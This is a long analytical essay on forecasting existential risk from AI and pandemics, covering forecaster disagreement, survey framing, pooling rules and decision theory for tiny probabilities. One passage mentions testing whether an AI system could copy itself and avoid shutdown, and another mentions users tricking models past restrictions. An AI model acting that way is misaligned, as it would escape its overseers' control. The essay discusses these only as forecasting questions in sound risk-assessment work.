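*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. Different starting probabilities would be enough to explain a lasting dispute. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, under which rational people can't disagree if they start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities. The same paper notes that real people seldom start with the same probabilities.

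Some participants had simpler explanations. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single early forecast, waiting more than a week for replies, and feeling no connection with a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another doubted that comment threads could ever settle questions this complicated.

The Institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project about AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between eleven "skeptics", mostly superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts. Staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the experts. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments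 well.

The median skeptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and finished at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank from a factor of 250 to about 170, but the debate did not cause all of that change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4.

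Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair, with one person from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another informative question for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. This matters when counting how many people hold a view, because ten people who follow each other's opinions provide less evidence than ten who don't.

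The groups agreed about much else. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. The groups disagreed about timing, with the median skeptic expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450 and the median concerned participant expecting it in 2045. The skeptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

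The two groups look much further apart when the baseline runs to 2100 than when it covers the next thousand years. The skeptics also did not consider their own figures negligible, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well across 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results AI systems achieved on three standard tests, while superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

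The three results would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 17 to 1 if they were independent, but they are not, since one burst of progress could raise all three scores. The results also don't settle the dispute about extinction. In the 2023 project, both groups expected very powerful AI this century, so a forecaster who raises her estimate of the speed of progress may still think humanity will survive it.

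Direct evidence on a narrower question has changed people's views more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists about a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use mid-2025 large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% for the internet group and 5.2% for the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

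Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecast was 0.3%. A quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half spanned a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median dropped from 0.3% to 0.2%, and forecasts of how the risk would respond to future trial results fell into a much narrower range.

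That is more convergence than the tournament produced, but some of it may be conformity, because the forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the results.

### How the question changes the answer

The format of a question can affect the answer more than any of these arguments. The Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered with a "1 in X" chance after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 400 million at the first median and about 530 at the second.

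In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader asked whether the experts' figures for AI were high because they were given as percentages. An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, thought the effect would be weaker in the tournament, because the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader replied that a weaker effect could still be huge. If a different format lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten-thousandfold, the median forecasts for extinction would become 10 in a million for superforecasters and 6 in a million for experts, making the superforecasters' median the higher of the two.

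The comparison changed two things at once, because the "1 in X" question also came with examples of very rare events. Another commenter proposed separating them by showing one group percentages with rare examples, such as a 0.00001% chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States, and another group "1 in X" chances with common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much of the effect comes from the scale and how much from the examples.

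Neither median should be treated as the public's real belief. A percentage scale makes it awkward to give an answer below 1%, while a comparison with lightning encourages a tiny one. Anyone who uses a survey to defend a baseline, whether near zero or 5%, therefore needs to explain how the question was asked.

### Averaging the effects

Suppose a funder has looked at the forecasts and is 90% confident that the baseline is 1 in 100,000 and 10% confident that it is 1 in 10. She is considering research that would cut the risk by 1% of its level, whichever baseline is right.

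Of 100 million hypothetical worlds that match her beliefs, 90 million have a risk of 1 in 100,000, so 900 catastrophes would happen in them and the research would prevent 9. The other 10 million have a risk of 10%, so a million catastrophes would happen in them and the research would prevent 10,000. In total, the research would prevent 10,009 catastrophes, or about one for every 10,000 worlds. If she had used her median baseline of 1 in 100,000 for every world, she would have expected it to prevent only 10, or one for every 10 million worlds.

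In general, if she gives credence *w*ᵢ to baseline *p*ᵢ, and the research would have marginal effect *m*ᵢ at that baseline, the expected marginal effect is the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ. The median, 1 in 100,000, would be the better choice if she had to bet on a single baseline, because she gives it a 90% chance of being right. But using it alone would leave out the baseline she thinks unlikely, which accounts for 99.9% of the expected benefit.

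When the research has the same relative effect at every baseline, she can multiply that effect by her average baseline, which is about 1%. This doesn't work if the research is less effective where the danger is greater. If it cuts the risk by 1% at the low baseline but by only 0.1% at the high one, the expected effect is about 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the average baseline by the average relative effect would give about 9 in 100,000, which is about nine times too high because it doesn't account for the research being less effective at the high baseline.

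If research opens a new route to catastrophe, its effect is about the same at both baselines, so the funder should spend her time on the new danger rather than the old forecasts.

### Rules for pooling several people's forecasts

The funder's 90% and 10% were her own credences. Now suppose she has only the forecasts of ten people, nine of whom put the baseline risk at 1 in 100,000 and one at 10%. To act, she has to form her own credences from these forecasts, and no theorem requires her to weight them equally or even to average them.

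The arithmetic mean of the ten probabilities is about 1%. The geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying the ten odds and taking the tenth root, is equivalent to averaging the log-odds and gives about 1 in 39,400. Research that cuts the risk by 1% of its level lowers it by about 1 in 10,000 using the arithmetic mean and about 1 in 4 million using the geometric mean.

The table shows how each rule, and the median, responds when some of the forecasters change their answers.

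| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1 in 100,000, one at 10% | 1.0% | 1 in 39,400 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The alarmed forecaster moves to 20% | 2.0% | 1 in 36,300 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The nine move to 1 in a billion | 1.0% | 1 in 157 million | 1 in a billion |
| One of the nine moves to 1 in 10^30 | 1.0% | 1 in 12.5 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The most common complaint about the arithmetic mean is that the highest forecast largely determines it, as the table shows. The nine low forecasts could each be ten thousand times lower and the mean would barely change, but the tenth forecaster can double it alone. If he wants the funder to act, he can say 100% and push the mean to 10%.

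A defender of the arithmetic mean can accept all this and still argue that the tenth forecaster is hard to ignore. If the funder gives him a weight of 1% instead of 10%, the pooled risk is still 0.1%, a hundred times the median. His weight has to fall to about 1 in 10,000 before his forecast adds no more to the pooled risk than the other nine's figure of 1 in 100,000. The funder may have grounds for a weight that low, such as evidence that he exaggerates, but the fact that he is outnumbered isn't enough. The same was true of model error, where a small chance that a reassuring argument was wrong could account for nearly all the risk.

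The arithmetic mean also keeps forecasts of separate risks consistent with the forecast of their total. Suppose Carla gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe from AI and 0.001% to one from a pandemic, Dev gives the same two numbers the other way round, and at most one of these catastrophes can happen. Both think the total risk is 10.001%. The arithmetic mean gives about 5% for each danger and 10.001% for the total. The geometric mean of odds gives about 0.1% for each, which adds up to 0.2%, about a fiftieth of the total they agree on.

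The geometric mean has a different kind of consistency, in that the funder can pool the forecasts before or after new evidence arrives and get the same result. Suppose all ten forecasters learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, so each multiplies his odds by ten. Under the geometric rule, the pooled odds rise tenfold in either order. Under the arithmetic rule, pooling first and then updating gives 9.2%, while updating first gives 5.3%.

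Reweighting the forecasters resolves this, though it takes more work. The alarmed forecaster thought the news more likely than the others did, so he deserves more weight once it arrives. By Bayes' rule, his weight should rise from 10% to about 17%. With the new weights, the arithmetic mean of the updated forecasts is also 9.2%.

A better argument for the geometric mean is that errors in estimating the probability of rare events tend to be multiplicative. If ten people look at the same evidence and each misjudges the risk by a random factor that is as likely to be too high as too low, their errors roughly cancel when the forecasts are averaged as log-odds. When the forecasts are averaged as probabilities, the largest overestimate dominates the result. The survey of the public suggests that errors of this kind can be enormous. But if every forecaster answered on a percentage scale that pushed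 the estimates up, they would share a bias that no averaging rule could remove.

A single forecaster can also distort the geometric mean by giving an extremely low estimate. In the last row of the table, one person's absurdly confident estimate lowers the pooled risk more than 300-fold, and an estimate of exactly zero would make it zero. The median resists extreme estimates in both directions because it ignores minorities, however well informed. If four of the ten forecasters said 10%, the median would still be 1 in 100,000.

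Any average can be too moderate when forecasters have independent evidence. If two witnesses have independent evidence, and each alone would raise the odds of guilt from even to 4 to 1, together they raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%. Both kinds of mean would leave the probability at 80%. A funder should likewise move further than the average when forecasters have independent evidence that points the same way, whether toward danger or safety. The forecasters in these studies had mostly read the same arguments, so there is little reason to treat their agreement as independent corroboration.

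The best rule for the funder depends mainly on why her forecasters disagree. If they hold rival theories, one of which is roughly right, she should use an arithmetic mean weighted by how credible she finds each theory. If they hold the same theory and differ only because of noise, the geometric mean is better. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the camps' worldviews clash, and the forecasts within each camp are surely noisy too. A reasonable compromise is to take the geometric mean within each camp, then the arithmetic mean of the results.

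The two camps' final medians were 0.12% and 20%. With equal weights, their arithmetic mean is about 10% and their geometric mean of odds is about 1.7%. These results differ by a factor of about six, compared with about 400 in the example of ten forecasters. The choice of pooling rule therefore matters less for a decision about AI research based on these figures than it does in the example, and neither rule gives a result near zero.

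### Asking for the effect directly

One can ask forecasters for the risk under different conditions instead of pooling their baselines and then guessing how research would change them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that did this with 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no condition and then assuming that AI had reached certain abilities by early 2026.

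| Condition | Median expert's annual risk | Difference from the unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% | +1.2 points |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | +0.95 points |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | +0.1 points |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. In the scenario where AI helps half of non-experts make influenza, the safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, about nine tenths of the increase caused by AI's help. A funder can use the 0.85 points to value the safeguards without first settling how likely an epidemic was before AI.

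The conditions can also be met early enough to be useful. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. On its face, the median expert's forecast should then have risen from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

Differences between the study's forecasts are not quite marginal effects, because its 0.3% forecast already includes the chance that AI acquires the ability in time. Suppose one forecaster gives that figure, puts the risk at 1.5% if AI acquires the ability, and thinks the ability 10% likely. Her numbers then imply a risk of about 0.17% without the ability, so the ability adds 1.33 points, not 1.2. If she thought the ability more than 20% likely, her numbers would be inconsistent, because the case where AI acquires it would alone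 contribute more than 0.3%.

A conditional forecast may also include risks that the condition doesn't cause. A forecaster who hears that AI has passed a difficult virology test will probably infer that AI is advancing quickly in other ways too, and will include the dangers of those advances in her answer. Isolating the effect of one ability requires asking her to hold everything else fixed, which is harder to imagine.

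Comparing medians can also misstate the expected effect. If three experts' forecasts rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, from 0.3% to 1.5% and from 1% to 9%, the median rises by 1.2 percentage points, but the average rise is 3.1 points. A study that wants the expected effect should therefore calculate each person's difference and then average the differences, with whatever weights seem justified.

Other work gives results of a similar size. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgement and a simple model to estimate the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. That chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also made a significant difference in a study of planning an attack. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median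 forecast was 1.3% assuming half of novices would succeed at the core laboratory tasks, close to the 1.25% in the 2025 study. This agreement is modest support, because the tasks and groups differed and shared assumptions could also produce it.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a stronger trial result would imply. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the success rate roughly doubles the forecast risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Assuming that risk rises in proportion to skill would therefore overstate the effect considerably.

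Forecasters can still disagree about the baseline when they answer conditional questions. If one starts at 0.005% and another at 1%, and both think an ability would multiply the risk by five, they will report effects of 0.02 and 4 percentage points. The funder still has to average these effects, but she doesn't have to assume that the effect is proportional to the baseline, because she can see from their answers whether the forecasters think it is.

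### Whether such numbers should guide policy at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways of justifying a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics, but nobody has such a theory of how AI and society will develop. The third way is personal judgement, and they regard the resulting numbers as guesses that look far more precise than they are. They also argue that success at forecasting ordinary events is little evidence of skill at forecasting very rare ones. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

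Much of the evidence above supports them. Forecasters who spent weeks on the question finished a factor of 170 apart, and changing the form of the question changed the public's estimates by a factor of 750,000. If a government adopted its probability of doom from one survey, the figure would depend heavily on how the question was worded and who was asked.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a related criticism using the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6, and a single figure would hide that most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance about the die. The paper argues that ignorance also dominates in AI risk, and it recommends reporting a lower number, called belief, and an upper one, called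 plausibility. Applied loosely to the ten forecasters, this suggests reporting a baseline between 1 in 100,000 and 10%, and a benefit from the research between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. Reporting the range is more honest than reporting either end alone, but the funder may find reasons in it both to pay for the research and to refuse.

One reply is that the objection rules out low estimates as well as high ones, including the estimate that premise (1) depends on. The objection helps someone who says the risk is unknown, but that person can't then treat the risk as zero.

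Another reply is that governments need some way to compare risks and are already asking for one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define those methods. They concede much of the sceptics' case. Engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. It is also difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. They propose breaking a scenario into steps, linking the steps in a model, and revising each step as tests and incidents provide evidence.

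In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI. Science may never produce extremely powerful AI, people may ban it, its goals may not lead it to destroy us, or we may be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four protections to fail, so its probability is the product of four numbers, each the chance that one protection fails given that the earlier ones have. They argue that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in these protections.

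Because the total risk is a product, a tenfold disagreement about each of the four protections becomes a ten-thousandfold disagreement about the total. If each protection has a 56% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 10%. If each has a 5.6% chance, the risk is about 1 in 100,000. Someone can reach the lower figure without being nearly certain of any single protection, but they need to be about 94% confident in the last one even after the other three have failed. That is demanding, because if three protections have failed, the fourth is probably in poor shape too.

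These four numbers are still personal judgements, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the method multiplies guesses. But it lets people argue about one protection at a time, and they may find evidence on it. The Active Site trial, for example, measured one step on the way to an epidemic, and most forecasters had been wrong about it. No comparable trial can measure the chance of extinction by 2100, so the objection is stronger against overall probabilities of doom than against conditional forecasts of particular steps over a few years. A funder who wants to know the total effect on extinction will still have to estimate some of the steps by judgement. The choice between these kinds of forecast matters when weighing the benefits of science against its dangers. *The Returns to Science* treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe in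 that comparison, while acknowledging that the forecasters disagreed substantially.

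## Whether a tiny change in probability should count

Suppose a funder concludes from pooled forecasts that a research programme would lower the chance of human extinction this century by 1 in 10 million. About 8 billion people are alive, so that reduction would save 800 lives in expectation, not counting anyone born later. Under premise (3), she should ignore a change this small, but nobody would call safer roads irrelevant if they would prevent 800 deaths for the same money.

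The roads save about 800 people whatever happens, but the research has a one in 10 million chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. The funder will therefore almost certainly spend her money without preventing an extinction. Premise (3) is justified only if there is a reason to treat this gamble as worthless even though it saves as many people on average as the roads do.

### Large stakes and repeated chances

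In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit counts ignoring small chances among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". One of his examples is voting in an American presidential election. On one estimate, a single vote in a large and closely fought state has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. With 200 million Americans, roughly the population at the time, the expected total benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the benefit to the average American if that candidate wins. If that average benefit is worth $100, the vote is worth $200 to the country, which is probably more than it costs to cast. Parfit had used the same example in a letter, *Correspondence* (1981), against writers who thought that utilitarians should ignore tiny chances and so had no reason to vote.

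He also imagines a nuclear engineer. It may be irrational to worry about a 1 in a million chance of killing one person, but few people would say the same about a 1 in a million chance of killing a million. Suppose that engineers ignore every risk of 1 in a million or less, and that each reactor has 1,000 components, each with a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With 100 reactors, we should expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

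Parfit concludes that we may usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it affects a very large number of people or when people take it a very large number of times. Almost everybody accepts the exception for repeated risks, because someone who runs a 1 in a million risk a million times has about a 63% chance of causing the disaster. Fewer people accept the exception for high stakes alone. A very small chance taken only once will almost certainly have no effect, and valuing it at 800 lives assumes that we should multiply the size of a benefit by its probability, however small that probability is. Critics of this assumption usually begin with a story about a mugger.

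### Pascal's mugging

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) retells a story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, drawing on earlier discussions by Yudkowsky and others. A stranger tells Pascal that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and offers, for ten livres, to use magic to give Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days there. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying. But if he puts the chance that the man is honest at 1 in a quadrillion, the offer is worth a thousand happy days on average, a good return on ten livres. If Pascal thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more days.

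Pascal can't avoid the problem by setting the probability at exactly zero because, as Kosonen notes, even a tour of the Seventh Dimension could then never change his mind. In a later version of the story, a man in a pub claims that a secret group is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery behind a certain ale is developing the vaccine but can't pay its electricity bill, so the listener can save humanity by buying him a pint.

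Some people think that working on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff is supposed to justify a sacrifice. Others reply that it can't be, because the risk from AI is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this reply relies on the wrong probability. In Thornley's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to hand over your wallet, because the chance that doing so would make any difference is tiny.

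The baseline risk alone doesn't show whether a project is worthwhile or a case of Pascal's mugging, although a low baseline limits how much risk the project can remove. A programme that halves a risk of 1 in 1,000 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which is far higher than the chance that the stranger in Pascal's mugging will keep his promise.

Thornley thinks that an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is also far better than that, partly because almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI laboratory. But those acquaintances may pass very little on. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of acting on what they heard, the message would get through all four once in 100 million attempts, and the person at the end might still be unable to prevent the disaster. Even so, 1 in 100 million is far larger than the probabilities that made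 the mugging absurd. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a forum post, observes that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million, and contrasts these with a 1 in 10^20 chance of some astronomical benefit. The funder's 1 in 10 million is much closer to the first figure than to the second.

### The chance of doing harm

The stranger in the alley either makes the coin land heads or does nothing. One reader of Thornley's argument objected that AI safety is different, because a small chance of preventing catastrophe comes with a small chance of causing it. The reader said that most people in the field believe some respected projects are making things worse, but disagree about which ones. For example, a technique for controlling AI systems might also make them more profitable and lead companies to build dangerous ones sooner.

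The marginal effect is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Suppose the funder's programme is equally likely to lower the risk of extinction by 4 in 10 million or to raise it by 2 in 10 million. On average it lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million, which gives the 800 lives. If the chance that it does harm is two thirds instead of a half, the average effect is zero. If the chance is three quarters, the programme causes 400 deaths in expectation. A modest mistake about whether the research raises or lowers the risk can therefore turn a good project into a bad one. Counting more people or future generations doesn't correct the mistake, because it increases expected losses as well as expected gains.

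Learning in advance whether this programme would help or harm can be worth as much to the funder as the research itself. She would then pay for the programme only if it helps, so the average reduction in risk would be 2 in 10 million, or 1,600 lives, twice what she gets by funding it without knowing.

The mugger's offer also has an uncertain sign. Some other being might punish Pascal for paying, and if that punishment is as likely and as large as the promised reward, the two cancel. But the mugger's word is at least some evidence for the reward. If the reward is even slightly more likely than the punishment, the mugger can make the difference matter by promising a larger reward, so uncertainty about the sign doesn't fully answer his argument.

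### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, gives a more direct answer, which is that we should treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, however much is at stake. Besides the mugging, he discusses the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Every possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. A player who maximised expected winnings would therefore pay any price to play, even though half the time the prize is only $2.

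Ignoring remote possibilities also helps moral theories with absolute duties. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) notes that these theories can give enough guidance about risk if people may ignore a sufficiently small chance of violating a duty. Without that allowance, an absolute ban on killing innocent people might also forbid driving, which always carries a small chance of killing someone.

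The difficulty is deciding how small a probability must be before we can ignore it. Kosonen describes three proposals. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, which reasonable men of that age don't worry about. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, which was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

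Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high as Monton's. The funder's 1 in 10 million is too small to count for Buffon or Condorcet, but it is 200 million times the smallest chance that Monton would count. Someone who adopts a threshold to avoid being mugged therefore has no reason yet to accept premise (3), which would require a much higher threshold. High thresholds have strange results when the stakes are large. Under Buffon's threshold, a project with a 1 in 9,999 chance of saving 8 billion people would be worth about 800,000 lives, while one with a 1 in 10,001 chance would be worth nothing.

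A threshold also needs a rule about what to count as a single possibility. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Alexander Pruss (2022) imagines a game in which someone picks a whole number at random from −1 to some very large number, and the player receives that many dollars. If the largest number is a million, the player can lose at most $1 and wins about $500,000 on average. But each outcome has a probability of about 1 in a million, so anyone who ignored outcomes that unlikely would have to ignore all of them.

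Catastrophes raise the same problem. Kosonen points out that we can divide "extinction this century" into extinction during each hour of the century. A century has about 877,000 hours, so if we spread Toby Ord's estimate of one in six evenly over them, each hour's risk is about 1 in 5 million. If we ignored every probability below Condorcet's threshold, we would ignore the risk in every hour, and therefore the whole one-in-six risk.

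One repair is to rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends. Dividing an outcome more finely then makes no difference, because the pieces stay in the same part of the ranking. But this version doesn't support premise (3) either. Kosonen notes that some futures could contain so much suffering that they would be worse than extinction. If such futures and good ones are both reasonably likely, extinction falls somewhere in the middle of the ranking, and the rule counts it however improbable it is.

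To dismiss the research, one has to ignore the chance that it makes a difference. Kosonen considers a donor who gives $10,000 to AI safety. There are three possibilities: an AI catastrophe happens whatever she does, no catastrophe happens whatever she does, or her donation prevents one. On Kosonen's figures, the last has a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, and ignoring it makes the donation worthless. Premise (3) needs this version of the threshold view, which can lead to circular preferences.

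Suppose the threshold is 2 percentage points, a figure that Kosonen admits is implausibly high but which keeps the arithmetic simple. The donor has three options:

| Option | Lives saved now | Risk of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 2 | 5% |
| Mixed programme | 1 | 4% |
| Safety research only | 0 | 3% |

If she compares the options two at a time, she prefers safety research to nets because the 2-point difference in risk counts. She prefers nets to the mixed programme because the 1-point difference doesn't count and nets save one more life. For the same reason, she prefers the mixed programme to safety research. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, and if she would pay a little for each swap, she could pay three times and end up with the option she started with.

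Comparing each option with doing nothing avoids the circle but can rank a worse option above a better one. Kosonen gives an example with two space programmes that cost the same, again using an unrealistic threshold, this time just above 2%. Without either programme, humanity lasts another billion years. The first has a 3% chance of extending that to two billion years and a 2% chance of extending it to five billion. The second has a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion, and does no better than the first in any circumstances. For both programmes, the chance of five billion years is below the threshold, so the rule ignores that outcome and ranks the second programme higher because it has the greater chance of two billion.

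### Letting tiny probabilities dominate

The opposing view is that every probability should count at full value, whatever follows. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defends the claim that for any guaranteed finite benefit and any probability, however tiny, there is some larger finite benefit that would be better to have at that probability. Most philosophers view this claim unfavorably and call it fanaticism.

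In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can either give $2,000 to a malaria charity and save one life for certain, or pay for research on running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. By expected value, she should fund the research, even if the charity could save a billion people. Those people would then die, and the research would almost certainly fail.

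Wilkinson agrees that this sounds wrong but distrusts the intuition, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings are good reason not to trust a gut feeling that 1 in 10 million is practically zero. They are weaker evidence against the judgement that a billion people shouldn't die for a chance of 1 in 10^100, because many philosophers who understand the numbers still hold it.

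The better argument is that rejecting fanaticism also has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose you could either save one life for certain or have a 99% chance of saving a thousand. Most people would take the 99% chance. They might also accept a slightly smaller chance of saving a million, and so on, each time giving up a hundredth of the remaining chance in return for a thousand times as many lives. After 1,604 trades, the chance of saving anybody is below 1 in 10 million. Anyone who rejects that final gamble must have been wrong to accept at least one of the trades, even though each one looked excellent.

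The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper describes another problem with rejecting fanaticism. Suppose you reject it but think that multiplying all the benefits in a choice by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. You will then sometimes have to prefer a chance of a minuscule benefit to an almost equal chance of a vast one, because the first chance is very slightly higher. To make such choices, you would need to know the probabilities more precisely than anyone does.

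Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let events their choice can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt, influence which option they choose. But people who accept fanaticism face a similar problem. Kosonen cites a proof by Jeffrey Russell that, given a modest further assumption, the principle that distant events shouldn't matter conflicts with another very plausible one. The other principle is that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Wilkinson defends the Egypt argument against Russell and another critic in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, so the point remains in dispute.

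Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the willingness to take such gambles "recklessness" and the refusal "timidity". They show that reckless theories also conflict with plausible principles about when one option is clearly better than another. Under these theories, even the smallest chance of an infinite benefit is better than any finite benefit for certain. That would be awkward for someone who wanted to prevent pandemics or AI disasters, because under such a theory she could always do better by looking for the most likely route to an infinite reward.

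Some philosophers and many economists try to avoid both problems by putting an upper limit on how much any outcome can be worth. Kosonen objects that this seems implausible in ethics, because it implies that saving some very large number of people for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number, even a trillion times as many.

The views on both sides of this dispute have serious faults, but the worst cases for each involve probabilities far below 1 in 10 million. The funder can value a 1 in 10 million chance of saving everyone alive without accepting fanaticism, just as Parfit's engineer can check a reactor without funding positronium research.

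### One researcher, a field or a government

The size of the chance also depends on whose decision we consider. Kosonen's figure of 1 in 10 billion for a $10,000 donation comes from assuming that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would cut a 0.1% risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 (1% of the original risk). The table scales this reduction in proportion to the money, applies an illustrative threshold of 1 in a million, and compares the result with malaria nets at $4,000 per life saved. The calculation is for a catastrophe that kills everyone alive.

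| Decision | Reduction in risk | Passes a threshold of 1 in a million? | Expected lives saved, of 8 billion | Lives saved by nets for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One donor gives $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | No | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| A foundation gives $10 million | 1 in 10 million | No | 800 | 2,500 |
| A government gives $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | Yes | 80,000 | 250,000 |

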